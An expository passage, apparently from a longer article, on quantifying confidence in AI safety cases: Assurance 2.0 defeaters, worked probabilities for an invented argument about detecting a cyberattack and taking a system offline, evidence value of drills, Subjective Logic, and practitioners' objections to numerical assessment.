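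Reviewing a safety argument differs from the task in *TASTE*, which is to predict which of two proposals experts prefer. A reviewer looks for a specific flaw and can question the author, so a model that does badly on *TASTE* might still be good at finding a case that breaks a step in the argument. The results matter more for judging whether a premise is reasonable, because there is often no such case to find and the reviewer has to rely on judgement. A developer who wants AI models to approve premises without people would need much better results than these.

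### Confidence in the cyberattack argument

Even a reviewer who finds no flaw may have doubts, and managers will want to know how much these doubts matter. Barrett and colleagues compare the problem to a weather forecast. A forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain, but we can also ask how much to trust the forecast. Similarly, a safety case might claim that the risk of a disaster is below one in a million, and a reviewer might be only 80% confident in the argument for this claim.

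Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used, postpones calculating probabilities until challengers have attacked the argument and the developer has dealt with their objections, called defeaters. If a defeater is still unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, however high their calculated probability.

Barrett and colleagues apply the numerical part to their invented argument that a developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. They assign these probabilities to show how the method works:

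| Sub-claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability that the warrant holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The emergency protocol takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The argument also needs the warrant that staff carry out these activities without delay between them, which gets 0.8. If everything is independent, the probability that the whole argument holds is

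0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The method also includes a more cautious calculation, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, as in the earlier example of twelve assumptions. The seven doubts here add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is zero. Only the multiplication assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that this bound does.

Each of the seven parts needs about 99.3% confidence for the total to reach 95% by either calculation, assuming equal confidence in all seven. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level of confidence for claims about future attacks, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. Such calculations also penalise authors who state all their assumptions. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to compensate, but the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

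The numbers may be more useful for deciding what to work on. If the developer refutes a defeater about the monitoring, and confidence in that evidence rises from 0.6 to 0.85, the total rises from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the defeater that staff might not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure raises confidence that they will follow it from 0.8 to 0.9, which raises the total only to 0.20. So the developer should apparently start with the monitoring.

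But this ranking depends on where the assessor enters the doubt. Staff behaviour under pressure also affects the warrant that the protocol test resembled real conditions, which has a probability of 0.7. If refuting the defeater raised this to 0.9 as well, the total would be 0.25, and neither defeater would clearly rank first.

### When more evidence helps

Repeating a test often adds little. For a claim *C* and two pieces of evidence, *E*₁ and *E*₂, Barrett and colleagues give the formula

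P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁).

The left side is how much the new evidence multiplies our confidence. It is large when we would expect the new evidence if the claim is true, but would otherwise find it surprising after seeing the old evidence.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident in the shutdown protocol after one successful drill that staff knew about in advance. Another announced drill would succeed 99% of the time if the protocol works and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so a second success would raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 81%. An unannounced drill at night might succeed 95% of the time if the protocol works, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't. Success in that drill would raise the reviewer's confidence to 95%.

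The reviewer still needs a source for these probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest adapting the Delphi method, which collects estimates from a panel of experts, by replacing the experts with language models. They argue that this would make the estimates easier for other people to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect. But a panel of models can give the same wrong answer every time, so the developer would first have to check the panel on questions with known answers.

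### Separating doubt from ignorance

A single probability can't distinguish a claim with mixed evidence from a claim with no evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose using three numbers instead. These are belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and they always add up to 1. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

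belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

If the shutdown protocol has passed 49 drills and failed 49, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. If nobody has ever tested it, uncertainty is 1. If there was no earlier reason to favor either outcome, the probability is 50% in both cases, but the developer should fix the protocol in the first case and run a drill in the second.

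These three numbers come from a system called Subjective Logic, which has different rules for steps that need all their sub-claims, steps that need only one of several alternatives, and steps that combine several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Herd and colleagues assign a rule to every link in a diagram and give each link its own numbers for how well the conclusion follows.

In their small example, belief in the three pieces of evidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. For each link, they assume a belief of 0.95 in the conclusion if the premise is true, and complete disbelief if it is false. At the top of the argument, belief is 0.74, disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.21. With perfect evidence, belief rises only to 0.86. The remaining 0.14 is uncertainty about the links, so more testing couldn't remove it. One branch needs only one of two safeguards. Belief is 0.76 for one safeguard and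 0.57 for the other, but 0.85 for the claim they support, so adding an alternative can raise confidence.

The result depends on whether the evidence is independent. DeepMind's model failed eleven tests of situational awareness, which the outside reviewers counted as about three distinct tests. If each failed test counts as one observation, eleven independent tests give a belief of about 0.85 that the model lacks this ability, while three give only 0.6. Herd and colleagues have a separate rule for dependent evidence, which averages opinions instead of accumulating them. But someone has to notice the dependence first, and the rule may not fit tests that overlap only partly. Herd and colleagues call a systematic treatment of this problem an important next step.

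### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Many safety engineers distrust all such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone can reduce a complicated body of evidence to one number. The practitioner who liked the methods had used Bayesian networks, which represent how claims affect one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates.

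Graydon and Holloway made the objection in more detail after studying the published methods. They found that the inventors usually illustrate their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or on historical cases, and that some methods can give implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough. A figure such as 0.74 may also make a manager more confident than the guesses behind it justify.

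Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the worst of this because it applies numbers only to arguments that people have already judged sound, and because its calculations are conservative. They add that the absolute values mean little, and that people should use them to compare versions of an argument or to decide where more work would help. This use is sensible, but in falling back on it they concede most of the objection. The managers originally asked how far to trust the argument, and they still don't have an answer.

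A weather forecaster who claims to be right 95% of the time can point to thousands of past forecasts, but AI developers have written few safety cases. A claim that a disaster has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year could be badly wrong for decades before anyone noticed. Developers could build a record for the smaller claims inside an argument, though. For example, they could predict how many planted errors nurses will miss, or how long an unannounced shutdown will take, and publish each prediction with its result.
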